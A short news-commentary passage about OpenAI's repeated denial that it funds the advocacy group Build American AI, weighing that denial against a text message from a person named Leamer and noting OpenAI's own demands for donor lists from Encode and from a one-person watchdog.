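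OpenAI again denied funding Build American AI after Leamer's text message, which is weak evidence against a repeated denial. Build American AI could settle the question by publishing its donor list. OpenAI has demanded donor lists from Encode and from a watchdog with one employee.
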